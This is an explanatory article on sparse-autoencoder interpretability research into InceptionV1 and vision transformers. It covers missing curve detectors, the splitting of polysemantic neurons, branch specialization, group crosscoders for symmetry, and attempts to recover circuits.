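The theory of superposition began as a guess about InceptionV1, but researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models. If polysemantic neurons arise because a network packs extra features into overlapping directions, an SAE trained on InceptionV1 should find features that are easier to interpret than its neurons. The Distill group had already described the neurons in the early layers in detail, so researchers could compare the SAE features with them.

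Liv Gorton trained SAEs on the first five layers, conv2d0 to mixed3b, for her 2024 paper *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. Her dictionaries had twice as many features as neurons in the first layer, four times as many in the next two, and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b. To save computation, she covered only one of the four parallel branches in each of those last two layers. For mixed3b she chose the 5×5 branch, where the Distill group had found all the curve neurons. That branch has 96 neurons, so its dictionary had 768 features.

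She judged features much as the Distill group had judged neurons, using feature visualizations and photographs. She sampled the photographs from ten equal intervals of each feature's activation to avoid being misled by the strongest examples. She also noticed that the copy of InceptionV1 in a popular software library differed from the original in one normalization step. This small difference changed the model's behaviour significantly, so she corrected it to be sure she was studying the same network.

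### The missing curve detectors

Cammarata and colleagues had seen gaps between the orientations of the curve neurons in mixed3b, with two large ones at the top of their plot and smaller ones at the bottom. They explained these gaps partly by double curve detectors, neurons that respond to two very different orientations.

Gorton repeated the earlier test with computer-drawn curves of many radii and orientations. Some SAE features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several gaps by responding to orientations that no neuron covered. Her evidence is plots of a subset of the new detectors, and she doesn't list their angles. Fel and colleagues returned to the curve detectors in 2026 and say that SAE features fill most of the gaps.

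An invented example shows how a network can have a curve detector that is invisible in its neurons. Suppose that one neuron responds with strength 1 to curves at 0 degrees and at 120 degrees, and another responds with strength 1 to curves at 0 degrees and to a fur texture. Neither is a clean curve detector. But if an SAE feature adds the two activations and subtracts 1, the results are

$$\text{0°: } 1+1-1 = 1, \qquad \text{120°: } 1+0-1 = 0, \qquad \text{fur: } 0+1-1 = 0$$

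Someone who went through the neurons one at a time would conclude that the network had no detector for curves at 0 degrees.

The newer findings correct the Distill account in a way that supports it. The ten neurons are real curve detectors, and the family is more complete than it looked. The number of detectors is less meaningful, because neurons and SAE features are both pieces of the single curved shape that Fel and colleagues describe.

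### Splitting polysemantic neurons

The double curve detectors seemed likely to be examples of superposition. Gorton looked at the three features that depend most on one of them, neuron 359 of mixed3b. Two were ordinary curve detectors, one for each of the neuron's two orientations. The third was another double curve detector, which is not what the superposition hypothesis predicts.

She suspected that the SAE had not completely separated the two curves, so she trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on feature activations. As the penalty rose, the double curve feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single curve features rose. If the penalty had simply lowered all activations, all three would have fallen. The result fits her suspicion, though it comes from one neuron and three SAEs.

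Two other examples are less dramatic:

- **Neuron 44 of conv2d1.** The Distill group had been unable to categorize it. The SAE split it into features for changes in brightness in various directions, for colour contrast and for certain line-like patterns. One of the brightness features was fairly easy to interpret across its whole range.
- **Neuron 376 of mixed3b.** This neuron detects boundaries and prefers fur on one side. The SAE separated it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation.

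Gorton calls her paper a very early report. She thinks its examples are typical, but she does not try to show this systematically.

The examples show that some meaningful features in InceptionV1 are combinations of neurons. They are weaker evidence of superposition, because features that are merely rotated relative to the neurons could produce the same examples. Settling this for the 5×5 branch would require finding more than 96 distinct, interpretable features. The paper doesn't report such a count or repeat Bricken and colleagues' check on a network with shuffled weights.

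### Features spread over several branches

Gorton trained on single branches because she expected the network to keep each feature in the branch whose kernel size suited it best, as it seemed to do with the curve neurons. In the latest version of her paper, she reports that superposition across branches is much more significant than she had thought.

She found this by training an SAE on all of mixed3b and measuring the share of each feature's positive weight that falls on the 5×5 neurons. The most concentrated feature had about 80% of its weight there, and some had almost none. The features most concentrated in the 5×5 branch tended to be curve detectors, which fits the Distill group's count of neurons.

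Branch specialization still holds as a tendency. It looked more clear-cut in 2021 because Voss and colleagues categorized individual neurons, each of which belongs to one branch, whereas a feature can draw on neurons in several. Gorton notes that the features she had already published remain valid, but that SAEs trained on one branch will miss features spread across several.

### Deeper layers

The later layers are a harder test because more of their neurons are polysemantic and the Distill group had less success with circuits there. Gorton also trained SAEs on these layers, but has reported the results less formally. She describes the features as good throughout the network, with interpretable ones even in the final layer. She looked at mixed5b, the last block of branches, in a blog post. Her published paper adds only that a small fraction of mixed5b features are highly concentrated in the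 5×5 branch, and that mixed4e looks more like mixed3b in this respect. She calls these experiments preliminary.

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) studied the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. His sparse autoencoders had 16 times as many features as the layer had neurons, and kept only the 32 strongest features at each position. He found that the 5×5 branch of mixed4a specializes in complex geometric shapes, as Voss and colleagues had guessed in 2021. In the next four layers, the same branch tends to specialize in animals. Its features in mixed4b often concern an animal's pose or position in the picture, while those in mixed4d and mixed4e tend to concern particular species. In mixed4d, colour features are concentrated in the 1×1 branch.

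These are examples rather than a survey, and the measure of specialization needs care. Bozoukov describes one mixed4c feature as specialized because the 5×5 neurons make up about 40% of its norm, meaning the length of its direction vector. But a small branch can account for a good deal of the length by chance. If a branch has a fifth of the neurons and a feature is spread evenly over all of them, the part of the vector in that branch has a length of

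$$\sqrt{1/5} \approx 0.45$$

or 45% of the whole. Without a comparison of this kind, 40% doesn't show much.

### Neuron families and symmetry

The Distill group found families of neurons, and the rotated or mirrored copies within them, by eye. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) tried to find both automatically.

A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that reconstructs several sets of activations at once, for example those of several layers. Gorton's version reconstructs the activations of one layer, mixed3b, for 32 versions of the same photograph. These are 16 rotations, 22.5 degrees apart, each with and without a mirror flip. If $x_0$ holds the activations at one position in the original photograph, the crosscoder computes

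$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x_0 + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d$$

where $\hat x$ is its prediction for the corresponding position in all 32 versions. Each feature's direction therefore consists of 32 blocks, which describe how the layer responds to the feature when the picture is turned or flipped.

To simplify, use four quarter turns and no flips. A feature for arches would have the blocks (arch, left curve, bowl, right curve), and a feature for bowls would have (bowl, right curve, arch, left curve). The two disagree in every block, but if the second list is shifted by two places they are identical. Gorton measures the similarity of two features as the best match over all such rearrangements $g$:

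$$S_{ij} = \max_{g}\, \cos\big(f_i,\; g(f_j)\big)$$

Rotated copies of one detector score close to 1. She then used an algorithm that places similar features near each other on a flat map. The clusters on the map largely matched the Distill group's families for this layer. Some clusters had further structure, such as one of corners and indentations ordered from angular to curved.

On a similar map of ordinary SAE features, the boundaries between families were less clear. Gorton takes this as an advantage of the crosscoder, but the two maps also used different measures of similarity. For the ordinary SAE, she compared the directions without trying rotations, so an arch and a bowl would not necessarily appear close together. The clearer boundaries on the crosscoder map may come partly from the measure instead of the features.

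The blocks also show a feature's own symmetry. A line feature would have the blocks (horizontal, vertical, horizontal, vertical), which repeat every half turn. Gorton plotted the similarity between blocks for three features of decreasing curvature. The curve detectors matched themselves only after a full turn, while the line feature also matched after half a turn. This agrees with the 2020 finding that mixed3b's curve neurons have no echoes.

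An automatic method found the same families, which makes it less likely that the Distill group imposed them. This evidence is not fully independent, since Gorton named the clusters using the group's categories. She also tested only rotations and reflections, while the Distill group had also described families that differ in size or hue. The crosscoder describes activations, so it doesn't test the group's claim that the weights between families rotate too.

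### Other vision networks

Studies of vision transformers offer a comparison, because these networks process images, as InceptionV1 does, but have a residual stream, as language models do. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of a standard ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features more interpretable than neurons in every layer. The researchers then labelled 6,600 features by hand.

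The second layer of the ViT has features for curves, which together cover all orientations. Other early features depend on how the transformer divides an image into the square patches it uses as tokens. One detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits neatly inside a patch. InceptionV1 slides its kernels across the image, so its early neurons have no such fixed grid.

Kim and colleagues also searched for circuits that explain how the models classify 1,500 ImageNet photographs. They measured faithfulness, the share of the model's score for a class that the circuit reproduces, averaged over circuits of different sizes:

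| Model | Circuits of SAE features | Circuits of neurons | Random circuits of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 94% | 61% | 30% |
| DINOv2 | 85% | 43% | 28% |
| CLIP | 82% | 32% | 27% |

The features did much better, but the neurons were probably a weak baseline. The SAEs were applied to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, and the neurons in this comparison appear to be its coordinates. The result therefore provides little evidence about neurons like InceptionV1's.

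None of Gorton's tests changed a feature's activation and observed the effect on InceptionV1's output. Other vision researchers have started to run such tests. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* that interpretations must be confirmed by controlled experiments, and they use each feature's direction to edit the model's activations.

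Drawn stimuli have also helped researchers study features other than curves. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models while moving an artificial sun around them, and searched DINOv3 for groups of directions that varied with the light. The strength of one group tracked the scene's brightness at every height of the sun, and the strength of another tracked the amount of cast shadow. Both groups responded to all twelve objects. Like the tests with drawn curves, this experiment compares a feature with a quantity that the researchers control.

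### Have researchers worked out the old circuits again?

None of these studies repeated the analysis in *Curve Circuits* with the new features, and the handwritten detectors of 2021 imitate only the curve neurons, so there is no comparable account of how the network detects curves in the gaps. Neither Gorton's paper nor Bozoukov's reports how an SAE decomposes 4e:55, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

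The closest thing to a new circuit is a small one that Bozoukov describes. It connects mixed4b features for left-facing and right-facing animals to a mixed4c feature for animal faces, which connects to three features in mixed4d, one for fluffy white dogs and two for dogs' legs. Like the 2020 dog-head circuit, it merges left and right, but he does not report the mutual inhibition that made the earlier circuit interesting. He also mentions that Gorton found a circuit between mixed5a and mixed5b.

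Bozoukov points out that the Distill group's formula for connections between directions, $n_1 W n_2^T$, can be applied to SAE features. He also describes removing the activation most closely related to a feature, finding the activation in the next layer that changes most, and looking for the feature that most resembles it. This finds a likely connection but doesn't show how the weights produce it.

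The formula leaves out the ReLU of every neuron that an SAE feature reads from, so going back to the weights is harder than the formula implies. Transcoders avoid this problem in language models, but none of these researchers trained one on InceptionV1.
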